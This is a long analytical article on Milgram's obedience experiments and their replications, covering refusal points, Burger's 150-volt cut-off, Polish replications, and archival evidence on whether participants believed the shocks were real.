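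About a quarter of those who refused in Experiment 9 mentioned the learner's condition. Others recognised the learner's right to leave but still carried on for a while. A 36-year-old salesman who had given 195 volts told the experimenter that he had no right to keep the learner there, and asked who would be legally liable. He then pressed five more switches before stopping at 270 volts, saying that he understood the learner's rights.

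Navarick argues instead that teachers refused in order to escape their own distress. He says the learner's cries make the whole procedure unpleasant, the learner's demand at 150 volts prompts the teacher to consider leaving, and the teacher leaves if he values immediate relief more than finishing. Navarick's main evidence is a conversation with Milgram that the psychologist Philip Zimbardo remembered. Zimbardo asked whether any of the people who refused then went to help the learner or asked the experimenter to do so, and Milgram replied, "Not one, not ever!"

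If Zimbardo remembered this correctly, it counts against seeing the refusers as defenders of the learner's rights. Distress doesn't clearly separate those who refused from those who obeyed either. When Milgram asked teachers how tense they had been at the worst moment, those who had obeyed reported slightly more tension than those who had refused. The comparison isn't fair, because those who obeyed had also stayed for the worst of the screaming, but it does show that a person can be very distressed and still not leave.

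### Did people who objected early go on to refuse?

Andre Modigliani and François Rochat (1995) used the audiotapes of Experiment 10, held in the Bridgeport office, to study what teachers said before they refused or finished. According to Navarick, they sorted the teachers' comments into six categories of increasing opposition to the experimenter. The earlier a teacher made a comment in one of the three strongest categories, the more likely he was to break off.

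One explanation is that objecting early makes it easier to refuse later. A teacher who speaks up at 90 volts has not yet done much that he needs to justify and has put his disagreement on record, while one who says nothing until 300 volts has given 20 shocks without complaint and would have to explain why the next one is different. If this is right, encouraging people to voice their doubts early would lead more of them to refuse.

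The finding would look the same, though, if speaking up had no effect, because people who arrived less willing to hurt a stranger would both object sooner and refuse more often. Refusers will also tend to have earlier first objections even if objecting and refusing are otherwise unrelated. A man who leaves at 150 volts must have made his first strong objection by then, while a man who stays to the end has 20 more switches to make his. A fairer test would be whether, among teachers who went past 150 volts, those who had already objected were more likely to stop later.

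The sociologist Matthew Hollander has since analysed recordings of 117 sessions. The Psychologist reports that 98% of those who refused had made at least one "stop try", an explicit attempt to end the session. That is unsurprising, since it is hard to refuse without saying so. More usefully, the article also reports that 19% of those who finished had made a stop try but then went on.

Most participants who continued to the end still resisted in milder ways. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison article *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side' may actually show how to keep it at bay*, Hollander says that people who finally complied had used some of the same forms of resistance as those who refused. The refusal rate excludes this resistance, as well as the breaches of procedure that PsyPost describes among seemingly obedient teachers.

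A social worker whom Milgram called Morris Braverman shows how a person can notice a breakpoint and still go past it. He began to laugh uncontrollably as the learner screamed. After the learner stopped answering, Braverman felt an impulse to refuse, but he asked, "Do I have to follow these instructions literally?" The experimenter said he did, and Braverman went on to 450 volts. Milgram points out that even by Braverman's own account, he had thought of changing how he taught the learner and had not really considered disobeying.

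### Why refusals became rarer

In both the 1963 study and Experiment 5, people who continued past the learner's first clear protest usually went to the end. Continuing past it may have committed them. According to Navarick's summary, Packer suggested that teachers who went beyond 150 volts may have justified what they had done, or felt bound to be consistent with it. If so, small steps would be dangerous mainly after the first breakpoint, when each further shock confirms the decision to ignore it.

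Refusal rates would fall at later switches even if obeying made nobody more committed to continuing, because the people most likely to refuse leave first. Suppose that 14 of the 40 men in the 1963 study were reluctant from the start and the other 26 would never have refused. Suppose also that from 300 volts, when the learner first pounds on the wall, each reluctant man still taking part has the same 40% chance of stopping at every switch. On average, 5.6 men would stop at 300 volts, followed by 3.4, 2.0, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 at the next five switches. The actual numbers were 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

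The fit is close because both the 14 and the 40% come from Milgram's results, so it isn't evidence that there were two kinds of men. Forty identical men, each of whom became less likely to refuse with every shock, could produce the same curve. We therefore can't determine from break-off data alone whether giving shocks made men less likely to refuse (commitment) or the men most likely to refuse had already stopped (selection).

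In one version of the Utrecht experiments on verbal harassment, with the experimenter out of the room, the refusal rate did not fall straight away. Participants had to make 15 increasingly hurtful remarks to a job applicant, who first asked them to stop after the eighth, and 36.4% made all 15. The percentages that Navarick reports fit a group of 22, of whom 5 stopped at the eighth remark, 4 at the ninth, 3 at the tenth and 2 at the twelfth. At the eighth, ninth and tenth remarks, about 23% of those still taking part stopped (5 of 22, 4 of 17 and 3 of 13). People who had ignored the applicant's first request were therefore about as likely to stop at each of the next two remarks as the full group had been at the eighth. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that ignoring a single request was not enough to commit them to continuing.

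When the experimenter stayed in the room, 91.7% made every remark, so hardly anyone stopped when the applicant made the same request. People who would stop at a breakpoint when alone may go past it while someone in authority is watching.

Milgram's experiments allow a rough comparison between commitment and selection. In the 1963 study, every teacher had given 20 shocks by the time the learner pounded on the wall. Nobody had left, so selection had not yet begun. In Experiment 5, the teachers had given only ten shocks when the learner demanded to be let out. In each study, 14 of 40 teachers refused. If each shock made it harder to stop, fewer should have refused in the 1963 study. The ten extra shocks do not seem to have kept anyone from stopping, even though Milgram considered the pounding more ambiguous than spoken protests.

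This still compares only two small groups, and the learner behaved differently in each. The totals might also be equal because opposite effects cancelled out. For example, the repeated protests in Experiment 5 might have led some teachers to quit, while the habit of ignoring protests led others to continue. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to use the same protest for every teacher and choose at random whether each heard it after five shocks or after fifteen.

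Procrastination could also produce commitment without self-justification. The economist George Akerlof proposed in 1991 that obedient teachers were procrastinating. Confronting the experimenter now seems more unpleasant than doing it later, so a teacher may put it off for one more shock, and then for another. Small steps would make this easier, because each delay would seem to hurt the learner only a little more. Navarick objects that Akerlof's model does not explain why anyone ever refuses. The model does fit Jan Rensaleer, the engineer who wanted to stop at the first complaint but stopped seven switches later.

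Navarick's own explanation is that people stop refusing because the end is near. He writes the value of withdrawing as

V<sub>w</sub> = V<sub>e</sub> − (V<sub>e</sub>\*/D + V<sub>c</sub>)

where V<sub>e</sub> is the value of escaping now, V<sub>e</sub>\* the value of the relief that comes at the end, D the time until then, and V<sub>c</sub> the value of having completed the task. As D shrinks, finishing becomes more attractive. With invented values of 10 for either kind of relief and 4 for completing the task, withdrawing is worth 5.5 when 20 switches remain, 1 when two remain, and −4 when only one does. This teacher would refuse early or not at all, without having justified anything to himself.

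The idea predicts that people at the same switch will refuse more often if they think the session has longer to run, which can be tested. It fits Milgram's experiment less well than it might seem to, because his teachers had little reason to think that 450 volts was the end. One man who reached that last switch asked, "Where do we go from here, Professor?" The experimenter had told the teachers to repeat the list until the learner knew every pair, which could not happen once the learner had stopped answering.

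A virtual-reality version of the experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) also contradicts the idea that people rarely refuse near the end. The learner was a computer-generated character, and the scale had 20 levels. Navarick reports that one of the 24 participants quit when the character first demanded to leave, after the ninth shock, and one had quit earlier. Five more quit later: one at level 16, one at 18 and three at 19, about 15% of those who reached that level. Navarick thinks the late quitters' stress had built up too slowly for them to leave at the usual point. People may behave differently towards a character they know is not real, but three of these participants stopped with only one shock left.

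## What did Burger's partial replication find?

Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, stopped his partial replication at 150 volts because most of the teachers who went past that point in Experiment 5 had gone to the end. Ethics rules had long prevented a full replication. If behaviour at 150 volts predicted the rest that well, he could spare participants the learner's screams and still estimate how many would have gone to the end. He ran the sessions in 2006 and published the results in 2009.

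### How Burger changed the procedure

Burger tested 70 adults, 40 in a basic version and 30 in a version where someone else refused first. He copied Milgram's Experiment 5 closely, down to the words in the memory test and the experimenter's lab coat (Burger, 2007, *Replicating Milgram*). As in the original, the experimenter used four prods, and the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts.

Burger made most of the changes to protect the participants. His team first interviewed volunteers by telephone and turned away about 30% of them because they had a psychiatric diagnosis, current psychotherapy, a history of serious trauma or one of several other risk factors. The rest filled in questionnaires on anxiety and depression and then talked to a clinical psychologist, usually for about half an hour. The psychologists were told to err on the side of caution, and they rejected more than 38%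 of the people they saw. At most about 43% of the volunteers passed both stages. Burger also excluded people who had heard of Milgram's studies.

Participants were told at least three times, twice in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked and still keep their $50. Their sample shock was 15 volts, compared with 45 in Milgram's experiments. The experimenter was a clinical psychologist who was instructed to end the session if he saw signs of excessive stress. Within seconds of the session ending, the learner walked in to show that he was unharmed.

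Burger and Milgram used different measures of who went past 150 volts. In Burger's study, a teacher who pressed the 150-volt switch heard the learner's protest and then had to decide whether to continue. If the teacher held out against all four prods, Burger counted a refusal. If the teacher got ready to go on with the test, the experimenter stopped the session at once and Burger counted the person as obedient. So nobody in his study pressed the eleventh switch, whereas everyone whom Milgram recorded as going past 150 volts had pressed it. Someone who would have begun the next question and then changed their mind counts as obedient in Burger's figures but not in Milgram's.

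### The results

In the basic version, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go on after 150 volts, compared with 33 of 40 (82.5%) in Milgram's Experiment 5. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time by Fisher's exact test. Burger concluded that people obey at about the same rate as they did 45 years earlier. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the results from two groups of 40 are also compatible with a fall of about 30 percentage points or a small rise.

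Burger expected less obedience when participants first saw someone else refuse. In this version, an actor playing a second participant started as the teacher and quietly declined to go beyond 90 volts. The experimenter then asked the real participant to take over, and 19 of 30 people (63.3%) were ready to continue past 150 volts. This was about 7 percentage points lower than in the basic version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

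Burger's result gives little reason to doubt Milgram's finding that only 4 of 40 teachers finished after two peers had rebelled, though the two seem to conflict. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, points out that Burger had changed the procedure in three ways. Burger used one rebel instead of two, and the rebel was less dramatic and left before the participant had pressed anything. The rebel also left before the learner had asked to be let out, so participants learned little from his example about what to do when that request came. And with groups of 40 and 30, Burger could have missed even a drop in obedience of nearly 30 percentage points. His result does give reason to doubt that every refusal, whoever makes it, will lead others to refuse.

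Men and women behaved similarly. In the basic version, 12 of 18 men and 16 of 22 women were ready to go on, which fits Milgram's finding of 65% for both sexes.

Burger also gave his participants personality questionnaires. People who scored high on empathic concern, the tendency to feel sympathy for others in trouble, voiced reluctance earlier than the rest but were no more likely to refuse, at least up to 150 volts. Objecting early may therefore not make refusal more likely. In the basic version, those who refused had a stronger desire for control over events in their lives, but this difference did not appear in the version where participants first saw someone else refuse.

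In *Obedience Lite*, Elms recalls an older comparison, for which he invited 40 of Milgram's participants back to Yale several months after their sessions. Of these, 20 had obeyed fully and 20 had defied the experimenter. The two groups did not differ on the standard scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used personality test, but the obedient group was more authoritarian. Elms and Burger measured different traits, so neither result confirms the other.

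Burger later checked the transcripts for participants who had spontaneously said they felt responsible for the learner. He reported in 2011 that 66.7% of those who stopped early had made at least one such remark, compared with 12.2% of those who went on. But people who refuse have to explain themselves to the experimenter, and "I'd be responsible" is an obvious explanation, whereas people who comply needn't say anything. A sense of responsibility may have led some people to stop, while others may have mentioned it because they were stopping.

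### From 150 volts to 450

Burger's estimate of how many would have finished takes one multiplication. In his basic version 70% were ready to pass 150 volts, and in Milgram's Experiment 5, 26 of the 33 teachers who passed 150 (about 79%) reached 450:

0.70 × (26 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.55

So about 55% of Burger's participants would have gone to the end, compared with Milgram's 65%.

The estimate assumes that people who pass 150 volts now are as likely to finish as those who passed it in Milgram's laboratory. This takes for granted part of the answer to whether obedience has changed. If people had become much more willing to walk out when the learner starts screaming, the estimate would be the same.

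The 55% estimate also assumes that the 70% who passed in Burger's study resemble the 82.5% who passed in Milgram's, but they may not. Five fewer people passed in Burger's study. If the five additional people who stopped would have quit later anyway, the remaining 28 were a more obedient group than Milgram's 33. In the extreme case, 26 of the 28 would have finished, which is 65% of all 40 participants, the same as in Milgram's study. The choice between 55% and 65% depends on an assumption about selection that Burger's data can't test.

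The 79% figure also comes from one version of the experiment. In Milgram's 1963 study, where the learner kept quiet until 300 volts, all 40 men went past 150 volts and 26 continued to the end, so the corresponding figure was 65%. Going past 150 volts predicts whether someone will continue to the end only if something happens at that point that leads some people to stop.

The estimate of full obedience is also subject to sampling error. With 40 people, the 95% confidence interval around 70% is roughly 55% to 82%, and the interval around 26 out of 33 is about 62% to 89%. Even if every assumption above holds, combining these two sources of error gives an interval of roughly 40% to 70% for the estimate. At least a large minority would therefore probably have finished, but the interval is too wide to show whether obedience has fallen since 1961.

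### Elms, Miller and Twenge

Alan Elms was unusually well placed to comment because he was Milgram's research assistant as a graduate student in the summer of 1961 and watched about 100 of the first participants through the two-way mirror. He and Milgram competed to predict who would obey. They came to recognise points after which a particular person would probably continue to the highest shock, but their predictions never became fully accurate.

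Elms called Burger's procedure "obedience lite". He mainly objected that stopping at 150 volts removes what made Milgram's experiment worth generalising from. Researchers already knew that people will follow mildly unpleasant instructions, such as eating bitter crackers until told to stop. Milgram had shown people continuing with apparently dangerous acts despite their own stated objections, while sweating, moaning or laughing uncontrollably, and most of this happened after 150 volts.

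Ending the study at 150 volts also leaves out many refusals. Elms noted that nearly two thirds of the refusers in the eight experiments Packer analysed had stopped at some level other than 150 volts. In Experiment 5, which Burger copied, 7 of the 14 refusals came after 150 volts, so on Milgram's evidence, a study that ends there misses half of the people who would eventually have refused.

Elms also thought that the safeguards had raised Burger's figure of 70%. Burger excluded people who remembered the Milgram studies, who should be among the hardest to pressure. He also excluded people who might have found the session upsetting, some of whom would surely have refused. And the 15-volt sample shock feels like "a slight tickle", as Elms described it, so participants may have concluded that the machine wasn't very dangerous.

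Nobody knows how many of the volunteers Burger rejected would have gone past 150 volts. They made up about 57% of the total, so if only half of them would have, the rate for everybody would be 0.43 × 70% + 0.57 × 50%, or roughly 59%, instead of the 70% he found. The bias could also be small, since Milgram's own participants were often both distressed and obedient.

Other safeguards probably pushed the rate down. Milgram's experimenter told people once that the money was theirs whatever happened, while Burger's participants were told at least three times that they could leave. Burger conceded in 2007 that each safeguard came at a "methodological price", naming both the screening and the emphasis on leaving. The two biases run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

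Arthur Miller, a psychologist at Miami University who had written a book on the obedience experiments, was less critical of the cut-off. He found the "150-volt solution" convincing and would have kept it but dropped most of the screening, because ending the session before the worst of the stress might have protected participants enough. He had doubts about comparing the two studies, because Milgram had reported both high obedience and extreme tension in the people who obeyed, and Burger repeated only the first finding. Burger did not report how his participants felt during or after the session.

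Miller also noticed a contradiction in the instructions. Burger's participants had repeatedly heard that they could leave at any time, but in the fourth prod they heard that they had no choice. Burger has not claimed to have a good answer to this. In Relias Media's interview *Comparing two studies*, he said that he ordinarily tells his experimenters to end a study as soon as someone wants to stop. In this study, participants had to say repeatedly that they wanted to stop, and he still wrestled with that, although nobody had been upset about it afterwards.

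Jean Twenge, a psychologist who studies differences between generations, thought Burger had understated how much had changed. She noted that disobedience among men had nearly doubled since the 1960s. She suspected the real increase was larger, because Burger's sample included many Asian Americans and stopping the experiment at 150 volts may have hidden some of the change.

Comparing only the men is sensible, since everyone in Experiment 5 was male. But their refusal rate nearly doubled on small numbers, from 7 of 40 to 6 of 18, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. If two of Burger's six male refusers had continued, most of the increase would have disappeared. Her point about the cut-off is harder to dismiss, because Burger's estimate of what would happen after 150 volts relies entirely on Milgram's data.

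In his 2009 article, Burger wrote that he was "as confident as a psychology researcher can ever be" that the comparison was legitimate, and two years later he was still defending it, using the 79% figure. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that the first ten switches predict anything, but it doesn't address Elms's objection that the later switches are where people do things they would have thought themselves incapable of.

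### What the replication leaves out about small steps

Burger's experiment cannot show whether the small steps caused obedience. Every participant in the basic version faced the same ten switches, 15 volts apart, with the same man giving the instructions. No participant started at 150 volts or went up 50 volts at a time. Participants would have been ready to go on if they judged each shock only against the last one, but also if they did whatever a scientist told them.

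The study also ends before most of the escalation. If people continue partly to justify what they have already done, a teacher at 150 volts has little to justify, having given only ten shocks, all before the learner asked to leave. The 20 remaining shocks would be much harder to excuse because they come after that demand. Miller suggested that obedience at the lower switches might be fairly willing, and that changes in how people see themselves, or the excuses they make, might set in only later. He counted that as a possible advantage, because researchers could study other causes of obedience without those processes interfering. But those processes are what someone studying the effects of gradual escalation would want to observe.

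The 55% estimate is for the last switch, but it adds no new information about how people get there. The 79% already reflects what happened among Milgram's participants, whether the gradual increase in voltage wore down their resistance or the reluctant ones had left by 150 volts.

Burger did find that most participants were ready to continue past a breakpoint when the experimenter wanted them to, despite a clear signal to stop and explicit permission to do so. When the learner first demanded to be released, participants knew they could leave and keep their money, but 28 of 40 were ready to go on.

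Few later researchers have followed people beyond that point. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) did so in *Shock Treatment* with 14 professional actors, who developed characters with a director and then faced Milgram's situation without knowing what was coming. This let the researchers restage five of his conditions up to the maximum shock. But 14 people across five conditions are too few to measure a refusal rate at each switch, and actors in character may not stop where they would as themselves.

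### Polish studies with the same cut-off

Most of the recent work with Burger's cut-off comes from the Polish group whose tests of Gilbert's hypothesis appear above. For *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) recruited 40 men and 40 women aged 18 to 69, and 90% of them pressed all ten switches. According to SPSP, nobody had run a Milgram experiment in Central Europe before, and the researchers wanted to know whether the region's history had affected obedience. Their results on sex and personality were inconclusive.

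This 90% and Burger's 70% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Poles are more obedient than Californians.

| Study | What counted as obedience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram, Experiment 5 | Going past 150 volts after the learner demanded release | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| Burger, basic version | Getting ready to go past 150 volts after the same demand | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Doliński and colleagues | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 90% of 80 |
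| Polish study of the experimenter's sex | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 88% with a woman, 90% with a man |
| Grzyb and Dolinski | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 36 of 40 who only tested the learner, 31 of 40 who had taught him |

Live Science's *Infamous 1960s Study Repeated* explains that the 90% were people willing to press the tenth lever. Someone who pressed that lever, heard the learner's demand and then refused to go on counted as a refuser in Burger's study, but would count as fully obedient under the Polish study's rule. Newspaper readers could easily have missed how low the end point was. Even an article for the British Psychological Society's magazine, *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing* (Smith, 2017), gives the tenth lever as 450 volts, when it is 150 on Milgram's scale.

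The difference also undermines the extrapolation. Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders* quotes the Polish researchers as writing that most of Milgram's participants who pressed the tenth button, "33 out of 40", could be persuaded to press all the rest. But 33 is the number who went past the tenth switch in Experiment 5, and 26 of those finished. Between 33 and 40 people must have pressed the tenth, so between 65% and 79% of them finished. Applying that range to the Polish study's 90% gives an estimate of 59% to 71% for full obedience, before allowing for sampling error or differences between the two scripts.

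Those differences matter. Grzyb and Dolinski cut the learner's final cry in 2025 to make the session less stressful, so their participants never heard the cry at which some of Milgram's teachers had quit and others had continued. A count of obedient participants taken before that point will be high almost regardless of what they would have done after it.

The Polish work helps answer one of Elms's objections. Grzyb and Dolinski used a 45-volt sample shock again, which people in their pilot studies found clearly unpleasant, and 90% of those who only tested the learner still pressed every switch. High compliance at these levels therefore does not require a weak sample shock, although they did not compare the two strengths directly.

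Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero (2025), in *Authority Knows No Gender*, used the procedure to test whether obedience depends on the experimenter's gender. In a laboratory study of 80 people, it made almost no difference. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, adds that the number of prods and the points at which people refused did not differ either. The researchers then asked 793 people online to imagine the same situation and again found no effect. The online answers are weaker evidence, because people predicted obedience badly when Milgram asked them to. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, compared a robot experimenter with a professor and found very high obedience in both groups of 20 people.

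Grzyb and Dolinski argue that Milgram's "teacher" never teaches anything and is really an examiner. So in their 2025 experiment, they had half of the participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner eight pairs of syllables, while he pretended to improve. They expected these participants to feel partly responsible for his later mistakes and to be less willing to punish them. Refusals were more common in this group, but the odds ratio of 2.6 has a confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.3, which includes both no effect and a very large one. A Bayesian analysis leaned towards no difference, though they describe it as not fully conclusive. Their later remark that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" behaviour is much stronger than these results support.

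They put more weight on the extra prods that these people needed. They note that in Milgram's sessions, most of the people who eventually quit had already needed urging. They infer that more of their own hesitant participants would have refused if the experiment had gone past 150 volts. That may be right, but Burger's highly empathic participants also hesitated earlier than the others and were still no more likely to refuse before he stopped them.

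## What do the Yale archives change?

Milgram published the last switch that each person pressed, but he also kept audiotapes, questionnaires and notes. Since about the mid-1990s, researchers have been able to use these records at Yale to study what people said and did between switches. Their work mostly weakens the idea that small steps led people to 450 volts. Many participants doubted that they were harming the learner, the experimenter persuaded people to continue despite their objections in ways Milgram never reported, and the memory test broke down as the voltage rose.

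### Did participants believe in the shocks?

Small steps could have led Milgram's participants into cruelty only if they thought the shocks hurt. Milgram maintained that most did, and Russell cites his figure that 80.1% of participants later called the shocks "fully" or "probably" real. Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata also compared how strongly participants believed the shocks were real with how strong a shock they gave. Milgram did not publish that analysis, which the historian Gina Perry found in the archive. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) report that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not.

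If belief made no difference, each variation would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The association is therefore probably real, but its size is less clear. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the team used 656 questionnaires, 56% of them from people who had refused at some point, and that believers were two and a half times as likely to refuse. The 56% adds little, since Haslam and colleagues had already found that 43.6% of participants obeyed fully across 21 conditions.

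The "two and a half times" could be a ratio of probabilities or of odds. If half of the 656 were full believers, a ratio of probabilities would mean that 80% of the believers refused, compared with 32% of the others. A ratio of odds, which such figures often are, would mean about 67% and 45%. Under these assumptions, full believers still make up roughly a quarter to a third of the people who went to the end, so disbelief could explain much of the obedience, but not all of it.

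In Scientific American, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris dispute even that. They also went back to Milgram's data, and they conclude that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. The two teams may disagree because they classify participants with some doubts differently. A man who thought the shocks were probably real is counted as a believer in Milgram's 80.1%, but Perry's team counts him among those who did not fully believe. Both teams could be right if obedient participants were mostly a little less certain and few of them were sure the shocks were fake.

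It is also unclear whether doubt came before obedience. Participants answered the question after the session, when anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to remember being sceptical. They also had more reason for doubt than those who left early, because they had watched the experimenter sit calmly through the screams and the silence. Asking participants before the first protest what they believed would have shown which came first, but it would have made them suspicious.

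Some participants certainly believed the shocks were real. Perry estimates that Milgram let about three quarters of his 780 participants go home without learning that the shocks were fake. *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) quotes one participant who spent the night in a cold sweat, afraid he had killed the man in the chair. Another checked the death notices in the newspapers for at least two weeks.

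### The reasons people gave minutes later

Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz avoided the problem of late questionnaires by listening to 91 interviews that the experimenter held, and secretly recorded, straight after the sessions. Of these, 46 were with people who had obeyed fully and 45 with people who had refused. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not* (Jarrett, 2017) gives the share of the obedient group who offered each reason for obeying at least once.

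| Reason for continuing | Share of the 46 obedient participants |
|---|---|
| The learner had not really been harmed | 72% |
| They were following instructions | Just under 60% |
| The experiment was important | Under 25% |
| They were fulfilling a contract | About 10% |

Only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". Hollander and Turowetz take this as evidence against engaged followership, the theory that people continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose.

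The most common reason covers several different beliefs, and two of the participants who gave it had not clearly seen through the hoax. One man told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He may well have thought the shocks were real and painful but trusted the experimenter to step in before anyone came to harm. Another "just figured that somebody had let him out", which suggests he believed the shocks were real until the learner went quiet.

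Trust also fits Milgram's other results better than outright disbelief does. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, obedience fell and several teachers secretly gave weaker shocks. This makes sense if the teachers had relied on the experimenter to notice danger and worried once he left the room, but they would have had no reason to weaken the shocks if they were sure the shocks were fake.

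A weakness of these interviews is that people were explaining themselves to the man whose orders they had just followed. *Just following orders?* (2017), a study of the same kind of interview, objects to treating such accounts as reports of what went on in people's minds. It argues that giving them was a social act, and that participants could draw on "obedience" as a resource. Telling an experimenter "You would have stopped me" is polite and shifts part of the blame to him, though the excuse can still be true. The interviews show that within minutes of the experiment, people readily justified their actions as harmless, but they don't show how many had relied on that justification at 300 volts.

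Russell accepts that many participants had doubts but denies that this spoils the experiment. The wall between the rooms meant that nobody could be certain either way, so a doubter who carried on was risking another man's safety. Some refused to take that risk, including one teacher in the unpublished condition where teacher and learner knew each other. He said he didn't believe in the shocks, but when the experimenter asked why he didn't just continue, he replied, "I can't take that chance."

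That is a good answer to anyone who thinks disbelief excuses the people who kept giving shocks. It explains less well why they continued, because a small chance of hurting someone is easier to accept than a certainty.

In an undated note, Milgram imagined paying volunteers $100 to receive real shocks of up to 450 volts. He guessed that his results would hardly change if participants knew the shocks were real. Emilie Caspar's experiments partly support his guess, because people gave real shocks on command, but the shocks were mild and the recipients had agreed to them.

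### How doubt flattens the climb

Doubt matters to the small-steps account because a teacher responds to the harm he thinks he is doing, whatever the label on the switch. In an invented example, that harm could differ greatly from the labelled voltage if a teacher multiplied each voltage by the chance that the shock was real, and his doubts grew steadily as the experimenter failed to react.

| Switch | Chance he gives that the shock is real | Voltage multiplied by that chance |
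|---|---|---|
| 150 volts | 90% | 135 |
| 300 volts | 50% | 150 |
| 450 volts | 20% | 90 |

A teacher who increasingly doubts that the shocks are real as the voltage rises finds the last shock easier to give than the tenth. Adams, the hypothetical man who refuses to go above 200 volts, would stop after 195 if he were sure the shocks were real. With these doubts, he continues to the end because he doesn't believe he is hurting anyone, not because the steps are small.

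Adams would still refuse if the experimenter asked for 450 volts at the outset, before he had any reason to doubt. Someone who compared the gradual climb with a single large shock would find more obedience in the climb and might credit the small steps, when the cause was what Adams had learned, or thought he had learned, on the way up. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show people the whole of someone else's session, including the screams and the scientist's calm, and then ask them to start at 450 volts.

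The multiplication is crude, because a one-in-five chance of killing a man with a heart complaint is much worse than a certain shock of 90 volts. Anyone who thought it through would see that, but few people in that room had time to. For the example to hold, doubt only had to make the later switches feel less serious than their labels.

If participants were certain throughout that the shocks were real, however, the whole escalation from the weakest shock to the strongest still needs explaining. The main evidence that they were certain is how upset they were.

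### Distress over a learner who isn't real

Niemi, Machery and Doris ask why participants would have been so anxious if they knew the shocks were fake. This is a good objection to the idea that most participants saw through everything. Many of those who heard the learner suffer trembled and sweated, whereas people in Milgram's silent pilot sessions went to the end without apparent concern.

However, experiments in virtual reality have shown that people can feel distress without believing the shocks are real. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) put 40 male students in London in a room whose walls displayed a virtual learner wearing their university's sweatshirt. The students knew he was a computer character. They read him word lists and raised the shock after each mistake, on a scale of 20 levels. He objected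 more strongly from the eleventh of the 30 questions and fainted at the twenty-eighth. The experimenter used only Milgram's mildest prod, "Please continue", and then offered to end the session if the participant was still reluctant. Six of the 40 asked to quit.

The researchers wanted to know whether people would try to help the learner while obeying. The correct word appeared in capitals on the wall, and they measured how loudly each participant said it compared with the other words in the list. To control for the effect of the capitals, they had another 20 students read the same lists in the same virtual room without a learner. The participants who faced a learner stressed the correct word more, as if to give him a hint.

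This result does not go as far as refuting Milgram's agentic state, although Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues think it does because people in that state should stop paying attention to the victim. The control group had nobody to talk to at all, not just no learner to hint to, and people may speak a key word more clearly whenever someone is listening. A virtual learner who received no shocks would have made a better control. The researchers also ran the control group afterwards, with students about five years older on average.

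The experiment also varied how participants thought about themselves. Before the session, some listed good things about science and what they had in common with scientists, while others answered the same questions about being a student. Those who identified more with science gave more help and hesitated longer before pressing the button, but reported less stress. Participants could evidently be concerned for the learner and committed to the experiment at the same time.

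These results weaken both sides of the argument over whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. Sweating and nervous laughter can't prove that they did, because people can be uneasy about hurting a character they know is artificial. But a participant who suspected a hoax may still have found it hard to press the next switch. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues say an earlier virtual version produced reactions like those in Milgram's laboratory, but less intense and with more obedience. That is roughly what one would expect if doubt reduces resistance but doesn't remove it.

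So even doubters may still have felt some resistance for the small steps to overcome. How much the steps contributed then depends on what else made people continue.

### How the experimenter departed from his script

Milgram reported that when a teacher resisted, the experimenter used four set prods and then let the teacher stop. Russell gathers evidence that the experimenter, played by John Williams, often repeated prods, changed their wording or used them out of order. Williams also had at least five more prods that Milgram never mentioned in print. Perry found that Williams kept strictly to the limit of four in the early conditions but became more insistent as the months went on.

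*'The last possible resort'* (Gibson, 2013) transcribes three sessions of Experiment 2 in which a teacher balked and Williams left the room, supposedly to look in on the learner. In the earliest, on 22 August 1961, the teacher had just given 120 volts and heard the learner complain that the shocks really hurt. He said he would not go on unless the learner agreed. Williams tried several of his standard lines without success, left for less than a minute and came back to report, "He seems willing enough to go on so please continue." The teacher then read out the next question.

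Two switches later, the learner demanded to be let out. Other teachers heard this as a volunteer withdrawing his consent, but this teacher had been told about a minute earlier that the learner was willing, so the demand may have sounded more like a change of mind.

Another man that evening, a water-meter reader, also said he would continue only if someone checked on the learner. Williams did not offer to, and the man quit. The tape was still running when Williams then asked Milgram what he should do in such cases. They agreed that Williams would check on the learner only if the commands had failed and the teacher had specifically asked for it.

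Williams did not keep to that agreement either. Two days later, a teacher at 315 volts offered to return his cheque because he could not bear the learner's "hollering". Williams left the room without having used the fourth prod, and afterwards told him that the learner seemed "perfectly capable of continuing". On 30 August, a teacher who had given 180 volts asked, "are we holding the man prisoner here?" Williams conceded that the learner did not seem particularly eager, but said they must go on. The teacher gave seven more shocks before trying again to stop.

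Milgram dropped the tactic from later conditions and left it out of his publications. The tactic can't have changed his figures much. Even if all three teachers went to the end and would otherwise have quit, obedience in Experiment 2 without it would have been 22 of 40 (55%) instead of 25 (62.5%).

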